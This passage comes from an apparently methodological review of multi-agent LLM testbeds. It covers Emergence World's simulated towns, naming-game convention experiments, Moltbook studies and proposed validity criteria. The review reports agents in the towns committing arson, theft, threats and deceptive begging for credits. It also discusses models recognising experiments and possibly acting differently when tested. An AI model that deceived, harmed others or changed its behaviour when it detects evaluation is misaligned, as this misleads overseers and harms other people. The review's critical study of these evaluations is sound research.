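Akkil and colleagues labelled the Claude town "stable deliberative governance", although 98% of its 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour. The prompt had told agents not to vote for everything, and they class approval above 85% as rubber-stamping. The voting rule may partly explain the high approval rate. The average proposal received 5.7 votes, and a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer supported it. If voting closed then, up to three agents who might have opposed the proposal never had the chance to vote.

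### One town is one observation

Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times", but they don't give a number, and they report one representative run for each. They say the exact figures varied but each town's general outcome was consistent.

The ten agents in a town share a history, like the eight copies that Zheng and colleagues studied, so they aren't ten separate pieces of evidence about their model. In the Grok town, one agent punched another on the first evening, and the victim hit back within a minute. About an hour later, a third agent threatened and robbed the victim. By the end of the day, five agents had broken the rules. Some of the later violations might not have happened without the first punch, so the five agents aren't independent evidence that Grok is violent.

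A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If the behaviour of any two agents in a town has correlation ρ, then m agents carry as much information about the average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten agents, that is 5.3 if ρ is 0.1 and only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5. A single run can't reveal ρ, because whatever pushes all ten agents in the same direction looks exactly like the model's normal behaviour. For outcomes of the whole town, such as survival, each run counts only once.

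The number of runs therefore matters a great deal. If the Grok town died out in every run, the data after three runs would still be compatible with a true collapse rate as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3), a one-sided 95% limit). After ten runs, the limit would rise to 74%. Four runs of each model would be a reasonable minimum for comparing two models. If one model's town survived all four runs and the other's survived none, a split that clean would arise by chance only once in 35 times. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows its statistics from classical simulation research, where researchers usually calculate uncertainty across independent runs for simulations with a fixed end.

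Cost is a common reason for running a town only once. Simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Prices have fallen since. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) calculate in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that 100,000 model calls by 100 agents would cost about $5 at mid-2025 prices for a very cheap model. But they assume only 100 tokens (short pieces of text) of input per call, while an agent in Emergence World reads several pages of instructions and memories at every turn. Even so, researchers who can afford one 15-day run with ten agents could often learn more from several shorter runs.

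### Can a town reveal a model's character?

Akkil and colleagues say that their results don't support ranking models or making causal claims about them, but elsewhere in the paper they write that a high crime count under identical rules points to the model rather than the environment. The more cautious statement is right. If the unreported runs agree as well as Akkil and colleagues say, the difference between the Claude and Grok towns is probably real for these prompts and roles. It could still change with other prompts, as cooperation did when Ye and colleagues changed the layout of a persona.

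The prompts also contained conflicting instructions. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation as ways to do so, alongside blogging and hugging, before adding that physical violence is criminal. The conflict mediator role included instructions to use "physical confrontations". The crime count therefore partly measures how a model resolves contradictory instructions. Companies also create such conflicts, for instance when a sales target clashes with a rule against misleading customers, but few would suggest fraud as a way to meet the target.

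In the mixed town, agents running the same model behaved very differently. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 114 and 102 violations, while the third, which had the conflict mediator role, committed three. The model alone cannot explain this difference, although Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates follow the model rather than the role.

Emergence World also argues that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, which it calls normative drift. Its main example is Kade, a Claude agent that broke no rules in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice. Kade then threatened the arsonist and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions there. The surroundings did affect Kade's behaviour, but this may be simple retaliation rather than a change in its standards, since nobody in the all-Claude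 town burned down Kade's home.

The Grok agents' violation rate moved in the opposite direction, falling from 4.6% among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues credit a "low-violation majority", although they also describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because two agents committed 91% of the crimes. But the rate may also have fallen because the Grok agents had fewer attacks to respond to, or because they filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. Rerunning the mixed town with the models assigned to different roles would help separate these explanations.

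Deception is even harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues had a language model flag possible lies, then checked the flags against the town's records. The records confirmed only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. In most confirmed cases, an agent begged for credits while it still had some. But one of the Grok agents had about 15 credits, announced that it was dying and never recharged, which looks more like confusion than fraud. The counts also exceed the number of separate episodes, because a false claim sent to five neighbours counts as five. All 29 flags in the Claude town, including those from the announced experiments, came from about six episodes.

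In one case, the testbed may have misled the agents. Residents of the mixed town voted to create an agent called Lux. The town's administrator, another language model, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent days preparing a welcome. The later audit counted a claim about Lux as misinformation about a nonexistent agent, even though the agent that made the claim may only have trusted the official record.

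### The case for long runs

Most tests of LLM agents last minutes or hours, while deployed agents may run for months. Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests miss problems that build up, such as small biases that compound through an agent's memory, alliances between agents, and bad habits that spread from one company's agents to another's. If they are right, the safety of a deployed system depends on the whole population and its environment, and testing each model separately is not enough.

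Their data support this well. Kade's thefts came on the tenth day. The Claude town had no flagged deception in the first nine days and 29 flags after that, so a test that ended after a week would have recorded none.

But longer runs also contain more actions, so rare behaviour has more chances to appear. Researchers could test whether accumulated history matters by comparing one 15-day run with fifteen separate one-day runs. If deception appeared repeatedly in the 15-day run but never in the one-day runs, that would be strong evidence that short tests miss it.

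Akkil and colleagues also report that the towns' overall outcomes were essentially settled within the first week, and suggest that early data could predict how a deployment will turn out. That would be useful, but five towns can't establish it. Each town had a different model or mixture of models, so knowing which models it ran on would predict its outcome just as well as observing it for a week. A proper test would need many runs of the same town, some of which ended well and some badly. It would also have to account for the Claude town, where the first week predicted survival but gave no sign of the deception.

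### How researchers validate simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies, found in a March 2025 search, that used interacting language models to simulate human social behaviour. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour seemed plausible, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. One person classified all the studies, so the exact counts may be off, but reliance on subjective checks was clearly common. About half of the studies used some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg regard as progress.

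They propose three minimum requirements. The validation should test the outcome or mechanism being simulated, it should use human data or preregistered experiments, and the results should hold over several runs. For example, a study of how a social network's algorithm affects sharing should check whether agents share posts as people do, not whether the posts sound human.

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) also criticizes researchers for often showing that individual agents are believable and then trusting the whole simulation, although a working agent is only a starting assumption of the model. In Smallville, for example, raters judged interview answers from single agents, not whether news spreads through the town as it would among people.

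Reproducing a well-known social pattern is weak validation too, since the model may simply remember reading about it.

### The PIMMUR principles

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) investigates this problem on a larger scale, with 576 simulations from 350 papers. Its name comes from six requirements:

| Principle | Requirement | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from each other | 85.4% |
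| Interaction | Agents respond to what others actually do | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information over time | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't dictate the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data | 36.1% |

Overall, 91.1% of the simulations broke at least one principle, though failing a single criterion was enough to count. Language models judged minimal control. They agreed only moderately with human reviewers and tended to object to harmless personality descriptions.

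To test unawareness, the researchers showed six recent models the instructions for each simulation and asked what it was about. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. An earlier check with older models and 39 papers found a rate of 50.8%. The problem may be growing as models improve, but the set of papers also changed. Recognition was most common for social dilemmas and other strategic games, at about 84%, and was only 25% for open-ended societies, the category closest to simulated towns. Models may therefore be less likely to recognise a simulated town as an experiment, but the category contains just ten simulations, and none of them met the realism requirement.

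Recognising an experiment doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves in it. The more direct evidence comes from five studies that the researchers reran with changes to meet the principles:

- **Fake news:** The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%.
- **Friends and enemies:** A theory in social psychology predicts that groups of three settle into balanced patterns, for example with two friends sharing an enemy. Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% when agents had to work out relationships from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt.
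- **Telephone game:** Messages became distorted faster once the prompt stopped asking agents to be as accurate as possible.
- **Following the crowd:** Agents changed their answers less often when they heard other opinions in a discussion instead of reading a count of votes.
- **Friendship networks:** A few agents still collected many more friends than the rest, as in the original study.

The fake news result is the clearest, because the only change was removing one instruction. It is a good example of researchers reporting behaviour they had asked for. Several of the other reruns changed more than one thing. For instance, in the study of crowds, a live discussion differs from a vote count in many ways besides being harder to recognise as an experiment.

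The friends-and-enemies study also needs a baseline. Five of the eight possible patterns count as balanced, so if relationships are always mutual, deciding each one by coin toss would produce balance 62.5% of the time. The original 60.7% was therefore weak evidence for the theory even before the rerun. The drop to 34.4% fits the researchers' observation that the agents had become friendlier. They often stayed friends with two people who disliked each other, which is an unbalanced pattern.

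### The defence of social simulation

Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept many of these problems but consider them solvable. They name five: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, humanlike results from unhumanlike processes, and poor generalisation to new situations. They suggest training models on social science data and giving them much richer background on the people they simulate. They argue that simulations are already useful for pilot studies and exploration.

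This seems right for pilot studies. If a simulation suggests a poor hypothesis, the later experiment with people will expose it, and little harm is done. The argument is weaker for whole towns. Anthis and colleagues mainly consider models that stand in for individual research subjects, and researchers can compare those models' answers with those of real participants. Nobody can easily run a human version of Smallville, so errors in how the agents influence each other could go unnoticed.

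### What changes when the agents are the subject

Much of this debate concerns agents as substitutes for people. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes studies of how a group of machines behaves, and some of the criticisms don't apply to those studies. Like lack of variety, excessive politeness or knowledge of social science may be a flaw in a simulated human town but an accurate feature of a population of LLM agents. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* also objects that the agents lack the human ability to learn independently, which is no flaw in a test of agents that will also lack it in deployment. One remedy in *The PIMMUR Principles* is to use models trained only on old texts so that they can't recognise modern experiments. This could improve a simulation of people, but a company studying its own agents would be testing the wrong model.

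The other criticisms still apply to studies of LLM agents. These studies need repeated runs just as much. They also need outside evidence, although it should come from records of deployed agents, such as the posts on Moltbook, rather than from human data. A study of herd behaviour among LLM agents still needs agents that actually interact. An instruction that produces the result by itself is still a problem, unless the deployed agents will have the same instruction. For example, if a company tells its agents to maximise profit, the test should include that instruction.

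Agents should be unaware that they are in a test because they may otherwise treat it as a game and behave differently when the consequences are real. They can still know about the prisoner's dilemma, since a deployed model will know about it too. The prompt in Emergence World described the agents as living in an "agent civilization" with many secrets to discover, and the arson tool was meant for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model could reasonably read this as an invitation to role-play. The company with several thousand agents would get better evidence by testing them in a copy of its own software, with the real prompts and tools and with simulated customers whose requests look like ordinary work.

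## Naming games and Moltbook: a laboratory result beside a live network

Conventions are arbitrary choices that work as long as everyone makes the same one, such as driving on the left. Researchers have used them to study how agents come to share a habit more directly than they could in a simulated town, which is poorly suited to the question. In simple games, groups of language models quickly settle on a shared convention. Researchers have found much less evidence that agents influence each other on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026.

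### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a label from the same short list of letters, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the labels match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
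4. The result goes into each agent's memory, which holds its last five rounds.

The prompt describes a game between two players. It doesn't mention that the partner keeps changing, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

Most groups had 24 agents choosing from ten letters. With each of the four models tested (three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), every agent eventually used the same letter. Three of the models reached agreement within about 15 population rounds, a unit of time that scales with group size. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters. Each model had at least 20 separate runs in the main setup.

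Agreement alone isn't very surprising, because a classic mathematical model in which agents follow a fixed rule for adding and dropping words produces a similar curve. The more interesting result is that the agents settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them.

### A few rounds by hand

In the simplest version, agents choose between Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 70B chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is too close to half to count as a preference. But groups of these agents tended to settle on M.

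A short run with four agents shows how this can happen. The pairings and first choices are invented, but the later behaviour follows the probabilities Flint Ashery and colleagues measured. In round 1, agent 1 chooses Q and agent 2 chooses M, so they lose 50 points each, while agents 3 and 4 both choose Q and gain 100 each. The model almost always repeats its choice after a success and almost always switches after a failure. So in round 2, agent 1 switches to M and agent 2 switches to Q, while agents 3 and 4 stay with Q. Agent 1 meets agent 3 and fails again, and agent 2 meets agent 4 and succeeds.

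| Agent | Round 1 (own choice, partner's) | Round 2 (own choice, partner's) | Chance of choosing Q in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, M | M, Q | 45.1% |
| 2 | M, Q | Q, Q | 99.6% |
| 3 | Q, Q | Q, M | 6.4% |
| 4 | Q, Q | Q, Q | 98.9% |

Three of the four agents chose Q in round 2. The chances in the last column add up to an average of 2.5 agents choosing Q in round 3, so Q's lead shrinks. If every Q and M in the table were swapped, M would have the same three-to-one lead, but the agents' chances of choosing M in round 3 would be 84.8%, 100%, 15.9% and 99.9%. An average of 3.0 agents would then choose M, so M would keep its lead.

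Most of the difference comes from agent 1, which has failed twice. An agent in this position follows its latest partner 84.8% of the time if that partner chose M, but only 45.1% if the partner chose Q. Small differences like this add up over many rounds until the whole group uses M.

A test of the model's first choice would miss this bias. A tester could find it in a single agent by supplying a history of failures, but would have to know which histories to try. If a company's agents had to agree on a shared file format or a default supplier, running the whole group many times would be a more reliable way to find out which option they tend to choose.

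### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how stable a convention is. They started with a group that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's established letter varied widely between models. For Llama 3 70B it could be as low as 2%, or one agent in 48, and for Llama 2 it was as high as 67%. It took more committed agents to overturn the letter that groups tended to favour anyway, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 test used a larger group and a shorter memory than the others. Still, the range is so wide that the 25% threshold found in a similar experiment with people would be a poor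 guide to any particular model.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. First, they argue that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options after a match, so it is trivial that agents repeat a successful word. Second, they argue that the models may have learned from their training data how such games end. When Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to 14 models, most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move.

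Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the narrowing rule is a standard part of the game and that the models misidentified the game. Every model they asked identified it as a game against one partner. If each agent had stuck with its first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. Recognising the game also can't explain why M beats Q, or why a committed minority can overturn an agreement.

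The reply is convincing about the bias and the minorities. It matters less for agreement itself, because a simple rule can produce agreement without any knowledge of social science. As with the prisoner's dilemma, such knowledge is also less of a problem when the study is about LLM agents themselves.

### A thousand agents without a reward

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reports on a study in which agents came to agree although nothing rewarded them for it. The study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), has since appeared in *Science Advances*.

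Half of the agents start with one of two meaningless options, such as "k", and half with the other, such as "z". The program then picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of every other agent's current choice and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to agree. They do, however, see exactly how popular each option is, and the main prompt calls the other agents "your friends". (Rewording the prompt made little difference to the most advanced models.)

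De Marzo and colleagues describe the results with one formula. Let m be the share of agents that support the first option minus the share that support the second. The probability that the next agent chooses the first option is approximately

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the crowd. Suppose 30 of 50 agents support the first option, so m is 0.2. With β = 0 the next agent chooses at random. With β = 1 it picks the first option about 60% of the time, which matches that option's current share, so the majority doesn't tend to grow. With β = 3 it does so about 77% of the time, and the majority soon snowballs.

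Complete agreement takes a stronger force in a larger group. If everyone agrees, the chance that the next agent breaks away is 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents will therefore contain about N · e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This is less than one if

β > ½ ln N,

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, which makes agreement harder still. Here are the largest groups that De Marzo and colleagues estimate could agree in a reasonable time:

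| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

The evidence for the largest groups is limited. GPT-4 Turbo had only one full run with 1,000 agents, and the figure for Claude comes from its majority force, which was still well above the threshold at that size. These results come from models that are now old. More capable models generally had higher limits, so current models may be able to agree in much larger groups.

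The naming game showed no such limit up to 200 agents. One difference is that agents in the naming game remember five rounds regardless of group size, while De Marzo and colleagues' agents read a longer list as the group grows. Poor counting doesn't seem to explain the limit, since the models counted about equally well in lists of different lengths.

The formula also works only when the options are meaningless. When they were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that they didn't always go along even with a unanimous group. Most choices that deployed agents make are between options that mean something, like "yes" and "no", rather than arbitrary labels like "k" and "z". De Marzo told Öz that this kind of agreement is only a starting point, and that the study doesn't establish that agents are ready to collaborate on anything complicated.

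### How Moltbook works

Moltbook looks like the discussion site Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and join topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) reports that it had over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February 2026. Far fewer were active. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found about 121,000 authors.

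Most agents connect through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an agent on its owner's computer. A scheduler wakes the agent at regular intervals (every few hours at first, every 30 minutes from early February). Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, for example by reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment.

### Do the agents influence each other?

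Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied Moltbook from its launch to 8 February. They used a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, with similar numbers for posts on similar subjects. The daily average of these lists soon changed very little from one day to the next, but individual posts stayed very different from one another.

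A stable average isn't evidence that agents were converging. With thousands of posts a day from a similar mix of authors, the average would settle down even if no agent ever read another's posts. The tests of individual agents are more informative:

- **Change over time:** Agents' later posts differed only modestly from their earlier ones. The changes had no common direction and didn't bring agents closer to the site's average.
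- **Votes:** An agent's next ten posts were no more like its most popular recent posts than they would have been if the votes had been shuffled at random.
- **Comments:** After commenting on a post, an agent didn't write more like that post than like a random post from the same day.

These are good tests, because the last two compare the result with what chance would produce. But the comment test looks at the 20 posts before and the 20 after each comment, so it mostly covers agents that posted very heavily within two weeks. Such agents may be the least responsive, since the most active agents changed the least in the first test.

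Li and colleagues found no lasting influencers either. A few agents stood out each day, but which ones changed from day to day. This is compatible with the "prominent hubs" that Li, Ma and colleagues found about five days after launch, since a single snapshot can't show whether hubs last. To look for shared memory, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking for influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. This is weak evidence of missing memory, because many posts on Moltbook get no replies whatever they ask.

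### Signs of norms and rewards

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive view from a month of data on 148,000 agents. They grouped similar posts and asked a language model whether each group followed a clear norm. Of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, 68.8% had at least one group that the model judged to follow a clear norm. When posts about creating a crypto token flooded the site, agents objected, including in submolts that the flood hadn't reached. One complained that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam".

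Recurring patterns don't show that agents learned them from each other, though. Agents that run on similar models and read the same instructions would produce similar posts without any contact. The complaints are better evidence that agents react to what is on the site, but there were only 305 among over a million posts.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most upvoted post. This needn't conflict with the voting test of Li, Li and Zhou, which concerns what agents write about, not how much. But it is weak evidence that agents respond to reward. If votes were easier to get in the first weeks, an agent's most upvoted post would tend to come early, and most of its other posts would come later whether or not it reacted to votes. Feng and colleagues also report that posts fit an agent's stated persona less well after its most upvoted post.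 However, the fit declined anyway during agents' first week, from an average similarity of 0.509 to 0.476, so the votes may not be the cause.

The studies found that conversation was shallow. Only 2.9% of the links between agents went both ways in MoltNet, and 3.3% did in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, compared with 22–60% on sites used by people. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, and that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply.

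### The effect of the checklist

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents behaved this way because of their instructions. Until about 1 March, the agents' checklist did not include looking for replies to their own posts. Almost two thirds of all posts went to "general", the only submolt named in the example code. Much of this was token spam, but the example code probably contributed.

The study used archived copies of the instruction files to compare activity before and after six changes. When new limits applied to agents in their first 24 hours, average first-day actions per agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When agents received a new checklist with an instruction not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%.

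Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents carry out explicit steps and ignore general advice. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Compliance with a limit that the server enforces is little evidence that agents follow instructions. The site was also changing rapidly for other reasons, and there was no comparison group. When the new checklist made replying to comments on one's own posts the top priority, the share of threads in which the original poster took part didn't rise, although only four days of data were available.

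Even so, "general" is a useful contrast with the naming game. Many agents made the same choice in both cases, but in the naming game they got there through repeated encounters, while on Moltbook they could have copied it from a file. You couldn't tell which had happened from the outcome alone.

### Who was posting?

It is often unclear whether a Moltbook post reflects an agent's own behaviour. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites reports that an exposed database let people post as any agent, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that the site claimed at the time. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms because they found almost exactly one account on the social network X for each agent, but one person can open many accounts, and 71.1% of these had a default picture and no description. Li found that four Moltbook accounts wrote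 32% of all comments over two weeks, often within a second of each other. Many of the interactions in which researchers looked for social influence may therefore have been spam.

Li also used the time between posts to try to separate autonomous agents from those that people were steering. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average. A value below 0.5 means the agent posted regularly, as a scheduled program might, and a value above 1 means its timing was erratic. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

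The viral stories are therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, but the 54.8% figure is doubtful. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts at random on one visit in ten would score about 0.95 with no human involvement, and a change of schedule, such as the one during Li's study, could push the score above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found erratic timing in 99 of the 100 most active long-lasting agents, but took it as a sign of automation because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes.

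Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had erratic timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that erratic agents had more attentive owners, though those owners didn't necessarily write the posts.

Researchers also don't know which models most agents used or what most agents could remember. Only 1.5% named a model in their profile. Li, Li and Zhou list Moltbook as a platform whose agents have memory, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no memory that lasts between sessions. Memory probably depended on how each owner had set up the agent.

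The observation periods were also short, lasting 12 to 40 days. Among agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had become inactive more than two days before the end of the 40-day period. Most agents therefore had little time to adapt to others, and an inactive agent can't remain an influencer. The data also stop in early March 2026, so they don't show how agents with newer models behave on Moltbook.

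### Does Moltbook contradict the laboratory?

The games and the network differ in almost everything that could produce agreement:

| | Naming game | 1,000-agent study | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward for matching** | 100 points, or a loss of 50 | None | None |
| **Options** | 2 to 26 letters | 2 letters | Any text |
| **What an agent sees** | Its last five rounds | Everyone's current choice | Part of a feed, plus whatever its owner's setup stores |
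| **Sign of agreement** | Same letter | Same letter | Similar subjects, shared influencers |

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether agents come to write about the same subjects (last row), and neither laboratory study claims that they do. Varied posts don't show that a group lacks conventions, since people who share a language still talk about different things. About 89% of early Moltbook posts were in English, for example, although this convention came from outside the site.

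The results are therefore compatible. The games show that language models can form a convention when the options are few and each agent can see what others chose. Moltbook suggests that putting many agents on one site isn't enough to make them adapt to each other. Agents there would contradict the laboratory result if they repeatedly faced the same arbitrary choice, could see how others had chosen and still failed to agree, but nobody has reported such a case.

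Researchers could narrow the gap by making the naming game more like Moltbook one step at a time, first removing the reward, then shortening the memory, then letting agents write any word they like. De Marzo and colleagues' study shows that agents can agree without a reward, but it also gave them a full list of everyone's choices, so it can't show whether they would agree with neither the reward nor the list.

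The closest thing to a naming game on Moltbook was the token flood. Its posts used a fixed format that anyone could see and copy, and using it correctly could earn money. On 9 February, 96% of posts followed this format. Li, Li and Zhou cite the start of the flood as rapid coordination, but their data end the day before this peak and leave out posts repeated more than 1,000 times, so their finding of lasting variety doesn't account for the most extreme copying on the site. The flood fits the idea that agents converge when they have a clear format and a reason to match it, but it could equally have been the work of a few people running scripts, and the published data can't rule that out.

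## Criteria for judging whether a testbed is valid

The naming games and Moltbook appear to conflict only if both are taken as evidence for the same broad claim about LLM agents. Most of the other cases also support a narrower claim than the one they seem to support at first. For each case, this table gives a claim that researchers made or that readers could easily draw from it:

| Case | Claim | Kind of claim | Main threat | What the result still supports |
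|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Wolfpack and Cleanup | Conflicting incentives lead agents to attack or free-ride | Mechanism | The agents learned from scratch on reward | Predicting where agents with separate payoffs will face pressure to free-ride |
| Particle worlds and Overcooked | Agents trained with fixed partners coordinate badly with new ones | Mechanism | Several different problems can cause low scores | Success with copies or training partners is weak evidence about strangers |
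| Melting Pot contest | The top-scoring agents are the best cooperators | Ranking | The score ignored harm to outsiders | High scores can come from exploiting outsiders |
| Language models in gridworlds | Some models are more cooperative than others | Ranking | Navigation, the interface and a model's partners all affect its behaviour | The dilemma in Cleanup still exists for a current model |
| Concordia contest | Some scaffolds make agents better at cooperating with strangers | Ranking | One small model and only five substrates | A few scaffolds helped that model in those games |
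| Repeated games | LLM agents cooperate at a characteristic rate | Rate | The rate changes with wording and model | Larger groups did worse in three games without communication |
| Simulated towns | Each model creates its own kind of society | Mechanism | One reported run per town | Violence and deception can appear, sometimes only after several days |
| Naming games and Moltbook | LLM agents form shared conventions | Possibility | The live network lacks the conditions of the games | Agents can agree when they have few options and see what others chose |

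Few of these results are wrong. The Melting Pot scores, for example, were precise but were poor evidence about cooperation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a test's validity depends on the conclusions people want to draw from it as well as on its measurements. A testbed can therefore be judged valid only for a specific claim.

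### Eight criteria

The criteria below are for claims that extend results from a testbed to a collective of LLM agents. Some come from published work and others generalise from the eight cases. Nobody has tested the list as a whole.

| Criterion | Origin | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the target | Published | All four kinds |
| 2. Check that the same cause produces the behaviour in both | Adapted from published work | Mechanism and rate |
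| 3. Check that agents are competent enough for their disposition to show | Synthesis of the cases | Mechanism, ranking and rate, if the claim is about disposition |
| 4. Use a score that agents can't earn without the named property, and count harm to outsiders | First half published, second half from the Melting Pot contest | All four kinds |
| 5. Vary the wording and use several model families | Published | Mechanism, ranking and rate |
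| 6. Vary the partners and the group size | Synthesis of the cases | Ranking and rate, and mechanism if the claim covers other groups |
| 7. Do enough independent runs | Published | Mechanism, ranking and rate |
| 8. Make a prediction in advance and check it in the target | Partly published | Rate, and any other claim that says what does happen in the target |

Possibility claims need the least, since one well-documented run can be enough, even if a different prompt would have prevented the outcome.

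*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* argues that even in exploratory simulations, a pattern should recur with different random seeds, survive paraphrased prompts and appear in several models. It should also lead to a prediction that researchers can test outside the simulation. These requirements make sense when the agents stand in for people, because a quirk of one model is not evidence about people. But a company about to deploy that model may need to know about the quirk.

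Claims about how often something will happen need to meet all eight criteria, and they change what criteria 5 and 6 require. The company should test the mix of prompts, models and partners its agents will actually have, because an average over arbitrary variations could be far from the rate in deployment.

A claim that something won't happen is also a claim about its rate, which must be close to zero. A simulation in which nothing goes wrong is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than one serious failure is of danger.

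### Auditing wording and design

For criteria 1 and 5, the most detailed published tool is TRAILS, a list of simulation choices that Ye and colleagues propose researchers should vary. It has eight design choices:

- **Agents:** the model, how the prompt describes the agent, its beliefs and reasoning, and its memory.
- **Interaction:** who meets whom and what they can do, and how researchers intervene.
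- **The whole system:** the environment, and the size and make-up of the population.

It also has five choices about how the same setup appears to the model: format, the order and authority of instructions, wording, how the prompt presents past events, and the order of the interaction.

The accompanying audit card has five steps. Researchers state the claim, list the choices they will vary, and write down what would count as preserving the claim before seeing any results. They then report how much the results changed and give a verdict of robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

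If a claim fails when a design choice changes, it is scope-limited when that choice is part of the phenomenon and implementation-sensitive when it isn't. In Ye and colleagues' simulated social network, slightly increasing the links between like-minded agents raised the share of interactions within the same opinion group from 46.2% to 54.2%. Who is linked to whom is part of what defines an echo chamber, so the claim that echo chambers form is scope-limited, meaning it holds for some networks and not others. The layout of a persona description isn't part of any theory of cooperation, so a claim of stable cooperation is implementation-sensitive if it fails when the description is changed from prose to bullet points.

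This changes when the agents themselves are the target. If a company deploys agents whose personas are bulleted lists, the layout is one of the real causes of their behaviour. The 76-point drop in GPT-5.2's cooperation would then limit the scope of a claim about those agents, and the company would want to know about it as it would any fault in its product.

An audit can also miss things. Ye and colleagues rightly say that finding no significant difference isn't proof of robustness, and their two studies of the network disagreed about which settings matter. In the later study, they treat neither a fixed game nor a social network as representative of all simulations, so passing an audit in one is weak evidence about the other.

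A result can hold in every variation of the testbed and still be wrong about the target. If the fish stock regrows in every version of a fishing game, rewording the game won't show what happens with a resource that doesn't regrow.

### Testing whether the cause is the same

*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* describes how a collective result can look plausible without good support. The gap in its title develops across four levels. A language model might tend to agree with people, so an agent that runs on it approves most proposals. Other agents take these approvals as evidence that the proposals are good. The group then reaches a consensus that nobody has argued for.

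Someone who read any single conversation in this group might find nothing odd. Li and Tao similarly reject the assumption that human-like behaviour in local interactions justifies conclusions about the collective.

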